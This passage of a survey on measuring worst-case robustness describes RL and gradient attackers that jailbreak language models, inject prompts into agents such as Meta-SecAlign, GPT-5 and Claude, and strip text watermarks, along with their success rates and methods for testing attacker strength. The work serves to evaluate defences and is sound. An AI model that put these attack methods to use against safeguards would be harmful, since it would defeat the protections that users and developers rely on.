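Summing over every possible response is infeasible, so the attack samples a few and uses REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. It weights each response by the difference between its score and the average of the others. For scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the first response gets a weight of 0.8 and each of the others about −0.27. The attack then looks for changes to the prompt that make the first response more likely and the others less likely. The method trains no attacker, since it changes only the prompt, but it isolates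 the effect of a better reward because the rest of the search stays almost the same.

Geisler and colleagues added the new objective to GCG, a white-box attack that uses gradients to choose replacement tokens in a 20-token suffix. They tested 200 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests:

| Model | Success with the fixed phrase | Success with the judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% |
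| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% |
| Llama 3 8B with Circuit Breakers | 2% | 23% |

For Llama 3 8B, measured robustness fell from 65% under the old objective to 27%. If the judge's verdicts were correct, the 65% figure was at least 38 points too high.

The same judge was used for the reward and the final evaluation, so some of the gain could come from exploiting it. A second experiment makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. Geisler and colleagues added the objective to a version of PGD for text and took the reward from a different judge. The success rate still rose on all five undefended models, though only from 17% to 22% on Llama 2 7B. They also report finding no systematic problem with the judging in random examples of successful attacks.

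On Llama 3 8B, an attack that changed the suffix at random and used the new objective to decide which changes to keep worked much better than ordinary GCG. For this model, scoring changes well mattered more than using gradients to propose them.

On all 200 requests, the attack success rate against Circuit Breakers rose from 2% to 23%. The paper's abstract reports a rise from 2% to 50%, but the 50% covers only requests on which the attack had already beaten the undefended model. The attack reused harmful responses from those successes as a starting point.

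Nasr and colleagues later reached 100% against the same defence with a trained attacker. Some of the difference comes from a larger perturbation set and more tries, because the published examples of their RL attacks are much longer than 20 tokens and each session counts the best of five attempts. But a developer who took the original 2% as a measure of worst-case robustness would have been off by 98 percentage points.

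### RL attackers for prompt injection

Prompt injection gives an RL attacker little to learn from at first. *Learning to Inject*, by Chen, Zhang and Tramer, explains that an attempt has to trigger a specific action with the right details, which random suffixes almost never do. If all eight attempts in a GRPO group fail, they earn the same reward, and the attacker learns nothing from them. When each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, only about 0.8% of groups contain a success.

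In *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) first trained a GRPO attacker that succeeded about 60% of the time against an undefended Llama 3.1 8B. Against defended or commercial models, its success rate stayed near zero even after long training. An evaluator who stopped there would have reported nearly perfect robustness, and could truthfully have added that the attacker was adaptive and had trained for a long time.

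The revised attacker, RL-Hammer, also earns part of its reward for success against an easier model, so it has some successes to learn from early in training. On 100 test cases from InjecAgent, another benchmark of prompt injections, it succeeded in 98% against GPT-4o, 72% against GPT-5 and 77% against Claude 4 Sonnet. Wen and colleagues write that the success rate was at least 80% on every target, but their table shows lower rates for GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet.

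Several groups have attacked Meta-SecAlign-70B, a version of Llama 3.3 70B that Meta-affiliated and academic researchers trained to ignore injected instructions. The results show how much an estimate can depend on the attacker:

| Attack | Benchmark | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attack text | AgentDojo, 80 cases | 5% |
| AutoInject, the RL attacker from *Learning to Inject* | AgentDojo | 22% |
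| Search by Nasr and colleagues | AgentDojo, 80 cases | 96% |
| GCG | InjecAgent | 5% |
| RL-Hammer trained against Claude 3.5 Sonnet | InjecAgent | 1% |
| RL-Hammer trained against GPT-4o | InjecAgent | 70% |
| RL-Hammer trained against Meta-SecAlign-8B | InjecAgent | 99% |

Results from RL attackers alone range from 1% to 99%. The RL-Hammer rows use the same method and benchmark and differ only in the model used for training. Meta-SecAlign-8B is a smaller model with the same defence, so training against it prepared the attacker well for the larger one.

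An attacker trained on one model doesn't always succeed against a similar one. An attacker trained on GPT-5 Mini succeeded 92% of the time against that model and 0% of the time against GPT-5. When Wen and colleagues trained an attacker on both models, it succeeded 72% of the time against GPT-5. A trained attacker's failure against a model it wasn't trained on is therefore very weak evidence that the model is robust.

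The AgentDojo rows may not use the same cases, and *Learning to Inject* (2026) studies suffixes, while the search attack could write other kinds of text. These differences may explain some of the 74-point gap, but probably not all of it. The search attack's result shows that RL isn't necessary for a strong attack on this model.

RL-Hammer has become a standard test for new defences. *Heads of Security* (2026) uses it on newer models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, and reports both the average over five runs and the result of the attacker that was strongest on average, to avoid relying on one lucky or unlucky run. Counting a case as vulnerable when any of the attackers succeeds would come closer to measuring the worst case.

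*Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a case in which a trained attacker revealed a difference that a fixed test had missed. An undefended Llama 3.1 8B and a defended version both rejected the benchmark's original injection. After 20 rounds of training, RL-Hammer succeeded against the undefended model but still failed against the defended one. This is a single case, and Wen and colleagues trained their attackers for 40 rounds, so the failure is weak evidence that the defence would withstand a longer attack.

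A standard attacker can also be weaker on some tasks than on others. *PISmith* (2026), which introduces a newer RL attacker, finds that RL-Hammer performs worse when the target must read long texts or retrieved documents. A defence tested with RL-Hammer in those settings could therefore look more robust than it is.

### Hand-written attacks and a published RL method

In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) wanted to test two defences with an attacker modelled on AutoInject. They struggled to reproduce AutoInject's published results in their setting, where the targets answered single requests instead of acting as agents. Hand-written injections succeeded against the same targets 82% to 88% of the time.

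If the researchers had relied only on the published method, they might have concluded that models were robust when a person could beat them with a few ready-made sentences. The published results were not necessarily wrong, since the setting was different and the paper gives no figure for the failed attempts.

They instead gave their RL attacker 16 hand-written examples to start from. They also turned off AutoInject's main innovation, a reward for improving on the best attack so far, because they found it encouraged novelty more than success. The resulting attacker succeeded nearly 100% of the time against undefended models. Much of that success may come from the examples, which were already effective before training.

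BCT and ACT both train a model to behave the same way with and without the injected text. BCT does this by matching the model's outputs, and ACT by matching its internal activations. On GPT-OSS-20B, the defence that did better against fixed attacks did worse against the trained attacker. One set of fixed attacks succeeded in 4.4% of cases against BCT and 29.6% against ACT, while the trained attacker succeeded in 57.4% against BCT and 37.0% against ACT.

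The two tests used different tasks, which could explain part of the reversal. However, BCT also did slightly better than ACT on the other fixed benchmarks, including the one that supplied the trained attacker's tasks. BCT is therefore probably better than ACT at stopping familiar attacks and worse at stopping new ones, at least on this model.

The trained attacker's figures count a case as a success if any of eight attempts works. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to work, 37.0% would mean a success rate of about 5.6% per attempt, and 57.4% would mean about 10.1%. On the same assumption, 50 attempts would raise the overall success rates to about 94% and 99.5%. Real attempts by one attacker resemble each other, so the increase would probably be smaller, but how robust either defence appears depends heavily on the limit of eight attempts.

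Shah and colleagues gave every attacker the same amount of training, based on when the reward levelled off on undefended models. This makes the attackers easier to compare, but an attacker may need much longer to find a way through a defence. When Nasr and colleagues tested Data Sentinel, the RL attacker scored badly at first, then improved suddenly once it had found a few partial successes. Ending training before such a jump would make the defence look robust.

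### A worst-case claim about watermarks

A text watermark is a statistical pattern that lets a detector recognise a language model's output. Many schemes use a secret key to divide words into two lists and make the model slightly favour one of them. The detector looks for more words from that list than expected by chance. To remove the watermark, an attacker paraphrases the text until the detector no longer recognises it, while trying to keep the meaning.

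In *RLCracker*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use RL to train a language model to remove watermarks from text by paraphrasing it. The attacker has no access to the detector. Its reward favours paraphrases that keep the meaning and resemble unwatermarked text in their word choices. The version at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, has "Worst-Case Vulnerability" in its title. Both versions highlight a success rate of 98.5%, compared with 6.75% for GPT-4o.

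The 98.5% is the best result in the main table, and it applies to one watermark, Unigram, and one attacker model with 3 billion parameters. On the table's five other watermarks, the same attacker succeeded on 66.5% to 77.8% of texts of the same length. GPT-4o's low figure is also a weak point of comparison, because nobody trained or tuned the model for the task. *Optimizing Adaptive Attacks against Watermarks for Language Models* (2024) had already reported that small models tuned for this purpose beat GPT-4o.

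A comparison within one attacker model is a better test of the claim. For Qwen3-1.7B, Huang and colleagues report results on 400 texts of 1,500 tokens, both after RL training and without training when the model simply reasons before it paraphrases:

| Watermark | Untrained, with reasoning | RL-trained |
|---|---|---|
| EWD | 42.5% | 62.7% |
| SWEET | 48.0% | 61.3% |
| X-SIR | 53.5% | 62.3% |
| Unigram | 4.5% | 77.8% |
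| KGW with self-hashing | 76.3% | 68.0% |
| PF | 55.5% | 61.0% |

Training improved the attack on five of the six watermarks. On KGW with self-hashing, though, the untrained model did eight points better, defeating the watermark on 76.3% of the texts, so the trained attacker didn't find the worst case there. The worst-case rate is at least that high, and taking the more successful of the two attacks on each text would probably give a higher figure.

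A paraphrase counts as a success only if its similarity score is above 0.7. This requirement is useful because an attack can remove watermarks without keeping the meaning. One rival attack removed 88% of Unigram watermarks but succeeded on only 0.5% of texts because it changed the meaning too much. But the RL attacker trains on the same similarity score, so it may learn to score well without fully keeping the meaning, much as a jailbreak attacker may learn to satisfy a judge.

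Huang and colleagues do define a true worst case. Their adaptive robustness radius is the largest change in meaning within which every allowed paraphrase still carries a detectable watermark. It plays the same role as minimal distortion does for images. They call this radius intractable to compute and replace it with one based on KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the detector's scores have an average of μ before the attack, a threshold of δ and a spread of σ, the replacement radius is at least

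(μ − δ)² / 2σ²

when μ is above δ. With an average of 8, a threshold of 4 and a spread of 2, for example, the guaranteed radius is 2. The proof assumes that extreme scores are no more common than in a normal distribution with that spread.

This guarantee covers only the average score. Suppose an attack within the radius gives half of the paraphrases a score of 2 and the other half a score of 8. The average is 5, which is above the threshold of 4, so the guarantee holds even though half of the paraphrases escape detection. The guarantee also applies to attacks that make a limited change to a probability distribution, while the experiments limit the change in each text's meaning. It therefore can't provide an upper bound on the worst-case success rate, and the gap between RLCracker and the worst case remains unknown.

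## Testing the attacker before trusting its failures

RL-Hammer's success rate against Meta-SecAlign-70B was 1% or 99%, depending on which model Wen and colleagues used to train it. When an attacker's results vary this much, a low success rate isn't evidence of a robust target unless the experimenter can show that the attacker is strong. Some of the evidence for the attacker's strength comes from ablations, which are experiments that change one part of a system and keep the rest fixed.

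### Changing one part of the attacker at a time

In *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs*, Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues (2026) ran ablations on a jailbreak attacker. At each step, the attacker's RL agent picks one of five ways to rewrite a prompt, and a second language model does the rewriting. The researchers tested it on four open models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, using 20 harmful requests, and repeated the training five times. They counted an attack as successful if the response was similar enough to a reference answer and contained no refusal phrase.

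They compared two rewards. The dense reward gives partial credit for any resemblance to the reference answer, while the sparse reward gives credit only above the success threshold. These are the average success rates:

| Target | Requests without an attack | Sparse reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.8% | 32.4% | 36.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.0% | 31.4% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 16.3% | 63.1% | 46.4% |
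| Tiny Aya | 38.8% | 59.2% | 49.4% |

The paper's results are more mixed than its abstract, which names dense rewards and long episodes as the main drivers of success. On the two Llama models, the dense reward did about four points better, with overlapping 95% confidence intervals. On the other two models, the sparse reward did 17 and 10 points better, and the intervals don't overlap. The dense reward did better in every test where a filter screened the requests and responses. Mohammedalamen and colleagues suggest that sparse rewards work poorly on well-defended targets because the agent rarely succeeds and so has little to learn from. *Learning to Inject* supports this, since its attacker did about 19 points worse on a hard target without a dense feedback signal, but only 2.5 points worse on an easier one.

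The definition of the dense reward may explain part of the pattern. The main text describes it as the average similarity over the requests, but the formula in the appendix uses the highest similarity among the requests the agent attacks at once. Under the appendix formula, the agent gains nothing from improving on the other requests. The sparse reward is much closer to the success rate the researchers measured.

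The researchers also tried episodes of 5, 10, 25 and 50 steps. Longer episodes helped the attacker on both Llama models, hurt it on Qwen, and made little difference on Tiny Aya. Replacing PPO with a double deep Q-network, a variant of Q-learning that uses a neural network, barely changed the results on any target. The reward and the episode length therefore mattered more than the choice of algorithm, but no single setting was best for every model.

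This is a problem for anyone who compares models with a fixed attacker. Qwen looks slightly more robust than Tiny Aya with the dense reward (46.4% against 49.4%) but slightly less robust with the sparse reward (63.1% against 59.2%). Both differences are small enough to be chance, but changing the reward moved Qwen's score by 17 points, far more than either difference between the models.

The study has no agent that picks its actions at random, so it can't separate what the trained agent learned from what rewriting alone achieves. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) includes this comparison. Its attacker succeeded 96% of the time when trained with the full reward, 88% and 82% when trained with two simpler rewards, and 64% when it picked actions at random. Two thirds of the full-reward success rate was therefore achievable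 without learning.

Similarity to a reference answer is also a loose measure of harm. Mohammedalamen and colleagues warn that some of the reference answers may be refusals, and the one successful jailbreak they print is mostly safety advice.

### Raising the distortion budget

An attacker with a larger budget can still make every change it could make before, so its success rate shouldn't fall. Carlini and colleagues treat a fall as a likely sign of a flawed attack. They also recommend running the attack with no limit. Any attack should then reach 100% success, because it can turn the picture into a picture of something else. An L∞ budget of 0.5 is enough to turn any picture solid grey, and no classifier can do better than guess on identical grey pictures.

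For an RL attacker, the experimenter also has to remove the step limit. Domico and colleagues' attacker changes five numbers per step, each by at most 0.05. Turning a CIFAR-10 picture grey could take ten changes to each of its 3,072 numbers, or 6,144 steps at five numbers per step. If the attacker still failed with that many steps, the likely cause would be its rule of keeping only changes that lower the model's confidence.

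The same reasoning applies to the set of actions. Mohammedalamen and colleagues doubled their agent's actions from five to ten, and its success rate fell. The agent could have ignored the new actions, so the drop must come from its training. Adding actions can only shrink the action gap, but here it widened the search gap by more.

Established attacks fail the unlimited-budget test too. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, ran two versions of Auto-PGD without a distortion limit on ten pictures for each of six published robust classifiers. The attacks failed on two to ten of the ten pictures, although pictures that fool the classifier always exist when there is no limit. This failure is a warning, but it doesn't measure the error at the normal budget. Five of the six classifiers came from RobustBench, where later attacks have rarely lowered AutoAttack's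 figures by more than half a percentage point.

Passing the test proves little, because even random noise would eventually pass it. The full curve is still worth plotting, because which of two defences looks more robust can depend on the budget. Dong and colleagues found that it can also depend on the number of iterations.

### Plotting success against training and queries

An experimenter can plot an RL attacker's success against the amount of training and against the number of queries allowed per input. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of iterations and checking that success doesn't rise. They report that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet usually level off within 100 or 1,000 iterations at an L∞ perturbation limit of 8/255. Black-box attacks may need more than 100,000 queries, so a few hundred per picture is a small number by that standard.

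Pintor and colleagues record the lowest loss that an attack has reached so far at each step, then divide the improvement over the last ten steps by the improvement over the whole attack. If the lowest loss fell from 5.0 to 1.0 in total, and from 1.2 to 1.0 in the last ten steps, the result is 0.2 / 4.0, or 5%. They treat a result of 1% or more as a sign that the attack stopped too early. The same calculation would work on an RL attacker's training curve, with a longer window because rewards vary a lot between episodes.

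An attack that stops improving may have reached its own limit instead of the model's. Maho and colleagues ran four label-only attacks on one EfficientNet image classifier. Two of them, SurFree and RayS, stopped improving within 3,000 queries, but SurFree levelled off at a much lower distortion, so RayS's plateau wasn't the classifier's limit. RayS minimises L∞ distance and the comparison used L2, which probably explains much of the difference. The other two attacks were still improving after 5,000 queries.

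By contrast, three white-box attacks on the same classifier all levelled off at the same distortion. This agreement is better evidence that the limit comes from the model rather than the attacks, although all three follow gradients and could miss the same failures. The equivalent for RL would be several agents with different rewards and actions all reaching the same success rate. A plateau from a single agent is weaker evidence, especially since Nasr and colleagues saw their attacker on Data Sentinel improve suddenly after a poor start.

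### Combining repeated training runs

RL training depends on random starting weights and random exploration, so two runs with identical settings can produce attackers of very different strength. Suppose five runs against one model succeed on 38%, 40%, 41%, 42% and 71% of inputs. The average is 46%, but the model fails on at least 71% of the inputs, because the last attacker found a damaging change for that many. Counting an input as a failure if any run succeeds on it, as when combining different attacks, gives a rate between 71% and 100%.

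The usual 95% confidence interval for the average of these five runs is about 29% to 64%, which excludes the 71% that one run has already achieved. The interval describes how well a typical run does, so it is sensible to report for a training method but is the wrong measure of a model's worst-case robustness. The table for the jailbreak attacker gives averages over five runs, so the combined success rates against those four models are probably higher.

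The example also shows why a handful of runs may be too few. If each run has a one-in-five chance of finding the strong strategy, five runs have a 67% chance of finding it at least once, and it takes 14 runs to raise that chance above 95%. An experimenter who stopped after the first four runs would have seen results between 38% and 42% and might have taken their agreement as a sign that the attacker had reached the model's limit.

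Combining runs uses more queries, and the stated query budget has to include them. If the judge is unreliable, combining runs also accumulates false successes, so someone needs to check the successes that only one run found.

### Attacking models that are known to be fragile

Carlini and colleagues advise testing a new attack on models that other researchers have already broken or that were built to be weak. If a defence relies on randomness, they suggest fixing the random choices and attacking again. An attack that still fails is probably faulty. They also suggest removing the defence while keeping any other changes that came with it. If the model still looks robust, something other than the defence is stopping the attack.

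An attacker that succeeds on an easy model may still fail on a hard one, as Wen and colleagues found with their first attacker. The fragile model should therefore resemble the target as closely as possible, and defences that researchers have already broken are good candidates. For example, an attacker meant for models whose defence disrupts harmful responses should first do well against Circuit Breakers. If it can't, its failure against a newer defence of the same type is little evidence that the newer defence is robust.

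To compare models, the experimenter should train a new attacker for each one, with the same number of training runs and the same effort in choosing the reward and episode length. The results for Qwen and Tiny Aya suggest that using identical settings on every model can favour one of them.

### Planting a weakness

Known-fragile models have an awkward limitation, which is that nobody knows exactly which of their inputs are vulnerable. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, get around this by planting a damaging change for every input they test. For each picture, the procedure is as follows:

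1. Draw random points well inside the perturbation ball, and one or more points on its surface, at distance ε from the picture.
2. Run the picture and all these points through every layer of the classifier except the last.
3. Train a new final layer with two labels, one for the picture and the interior points and the other for the surface points. Skip the picture if the new layer can't separate the two groups perfectly.
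4. Run the original attack, unchanged, on the new classifier.

Every surface point now changes the label and lies within the budget, so an attack that fails has missed a change that would have worked. The score is the share of pictures on which the attack succeeds, and the pass mark is 0.95. Only the last layer changes, so the new classifier should keep most of the features that made the original hard to attack.

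An attack can score high just because the test is easy, so Zimmermann and colleagues also try random points from the ball, about as many as the attack makes queries. They can make the test harder by adding interior points or by moving the boundary between the two labels closer to the surface points, which shrinks the damaging region. In one example, three attacks had left the original classifier with robust accuracies of 32.32%, 8.16% and 0.71%. As the test got harder, the scores of the two weaker attacks fell while the strongest stayed at 1.0. They recommend starting with the hardest version, making it easier until the attack nearly always succeeds, and then checking that random points succeed much less often.

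They applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, all of which stronger attacks eventually broke. Eleven evaluations failed it. One scored 0.04, meaning the attack found a planted change for 4% of the pictures, because a coding error let some of the model's internal statistics shift during the attack. After they fixed the error and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the score rose to 1.0 and the defence's robust accuracy fell from the published 60.15% to at most 1%.

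Defences that reject suspicious inputs need two versions of the test. The attack must find a planted change that the detector accepts in one version and one that it rejects in the other. An attack that ignores the detector shouldn't pass both. The published attack on one such defence scored 0.26 and 0.63. A new attack that accounted for the detector scored 0.99 and cut robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

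Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack tried to move each picture away from the label the model had predicted instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test can't detect this flaw because the new classifier starts with no mistakes. In the other, random points succeeded on more than 75% of pictures, and the researchers couldn't make the test harder. Four of the improved attacks failed the test even though they broke the defences, so failing the test doesn't invalidate an attack's successes.

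The test is harder to apply to RL attackers because it builds a new classifier for every picture. That suits attacks that start afresh each time, but a trained policy relies on what it learned from one model and would have to be retrained for each picture. Domico and colleagues' training may have used roughly 2.5 million queries, and at that rate 200 pictures would take 500 million. An option that needs fewer queries is to plant one kind of weakness in a copy of the whole model, for instance by fine-tuning it to fail on inputs with some unusual feature, and then train the attacker on that copy. The people who train the attacker shouldn't know the feature, or they may steer the attacker towards it.

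### From planted failures to an estimate

Planted weaknesses can also help to estimate how many real failures an attacker missed. Suppose that an attacker finds 150 of 200 planted failures, or 75%, and succeeds on 30% of real inputs. If real failures are as easy to find as planted ones, then

share of inputs that are vulnerable = 30% / 0.75 = 40%

The measured robustness of 70% would then be 10 points too high. If real failures are harder to find, the share of vulnerable inputs is larger. It would be 60% if the attacker found 50% of real failures, and 100% if it found only 30%. If real failures are easier to find, the share is between 30% and 40%.

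Sampling error matters much less than the unknown difficulty of the real failures. With 200 planted failures, the 95% interval for the detection rate is about 69% to 81%, which puts the estimate between 37% and 43%. Testing 2,000 planted failures would narrow that range, but it would not make the planted failures more like the real ones. On a defended model, the real failures are probably harder to find than average because the developers will have removed the easy ones, so the 40% estimate is more likely to be too low than too high.

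A score from Zimmermann and colleagues' procedure shouldn't go into this formula. They adjust the difficulty until the attack nearly always succeeds, so a score of 0.95 doesn't mean the attack finds 95% of real failures. The experimenter has to fix the difficulty before running the attack for the estimate.

### Checklists and warning signs

The 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues includes several other checks. Attacks should differ in kind, since running two nearly identical ones adds little. A white-box attack should succeed on almost every input where a black-box attack does, and exceptions suggest masked gradients. Starting an attack from random points near the picture can reduce the distortion it needs by 10%, and the checklist cites earlier work that found ten starting points effective. Aiming at each wrong label in turn sometimes works better than an untargeted attack. The checklist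 also recommends trying a few hundred thousand random changes on about a hundred inputs, because if this finds a failure that the main attack missed, the main attack needs improvement.

Pintor and colleagues automate part of this with six indicators that an attack has gone wrong. They designed the indicators for gradient attacks, but most have a plausible counterpart for RL. The right-hand column below is an extension of their idea that nobody appears to have tested:

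| Warning sign in a gradient attack | Counterpart in an RL attacker |
|---|---|
| The gradient is zero or the computer can't calculate it | Nearly all attempts earn the same reward |
| The loss varies by 10% or more within a tiny distance of the input | The same attempt earns very different rewards when repeated |
| The attack found a damaging input but returned a later, harmless one | The evaluator checks only the last step of an episode |
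| The loss was still falling when the attack stopped | Success was still rising when training stopped |
| The attack fools a substitute model but not the target | The attacker succeeds on its training model but not the target |
| The attack fails without a distortion limit | The attacker fails without a limit on distortion or steps |

In 2021, the PGD code in the four most widely used attack libraries had a bug that made it return the last image even if an earlier one had fooled the model. An RL evaluator can avoid this by saving every query and counting the attack as a success if any of them fooled the model.

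All seven flawed evaluations that Pintor and colleagues examined triggered at least one indicator, while two sound evaluations triggered none. For an ensemble of networks, raising PGD from 10 to 100 steps cut measured robust accuracy from 48% to zero. For the k-Winners-Take-All defence, averaging the gradients, fixing the code and running more steps cut it from 67% to 9%. The repaired evaluation still triggered two indicators, so even 9% may be too high. The researchers used only 100 images per model and chose most of the seven flawed evaluations because earlier work had shown them to be wrong, so the experiment doesn't show how well the indicators would work on an unselected set of papers.

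### What a pass is worth

No finite set of tests can rule out a stronger attacker. Carlini and colleagues say that some completely ineffective defences probably satisfy their whole checklist, and they call its items "neither necessary nor sufficient". Pintor and colleagues warn that a more powerful attack may exist even when no indicator triggers. Fully ruling out a stronger attacker requires an exact method or a certified bound.

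The tests are still useful for rejecting weak attackers. Zimmermann and colleagues compare a robustness evaluation to a mathematical proof. An error in one line invalidates the proof but doesn't show that the theorem is false. Similarly, when an attacker misses most planted failures, the model may still be robust, but the attacker's inability to break it is no evidence that it is.

A pass should also raise confidence in an attacker somewhat. In the study of 13 defences, 2 of the 13 original attacks passed the planted-weakness test, compared with 9 of the 13 improved attacks. If these rates held elsewhere, and an untested attack were equally likely to be as weak as the originals or as strong as the improved ones, a pass would raise the chance that it was strong from 50% to 82%. This figure is rough because the sample is small and selected. It would fall if developers began tuning their attackers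 to pass this test, since a pass would then be weaker evidence that an attacker can find real failures.

### What to disclose

A published estimate of worst-case robustness from an RL attacker should include:

- the threat model, including the perturbation set, the attacker's access and the query budget, with training queries listed separately
- the model's accuracy without an attack and the exact definition of success
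- the actions, reward, episode length and training algorithm, and how much tuning each target received
- the result of every training run, including abandoned ones, and the combined result per input
- curves of success against distortion, queries and training
- results for a random policy, for the strongest other attack available, and for models known to be fragile
- the planted-weakness score, the difficulty of the test and the score of random search
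- the code and the tested model, or the reason for withholding them
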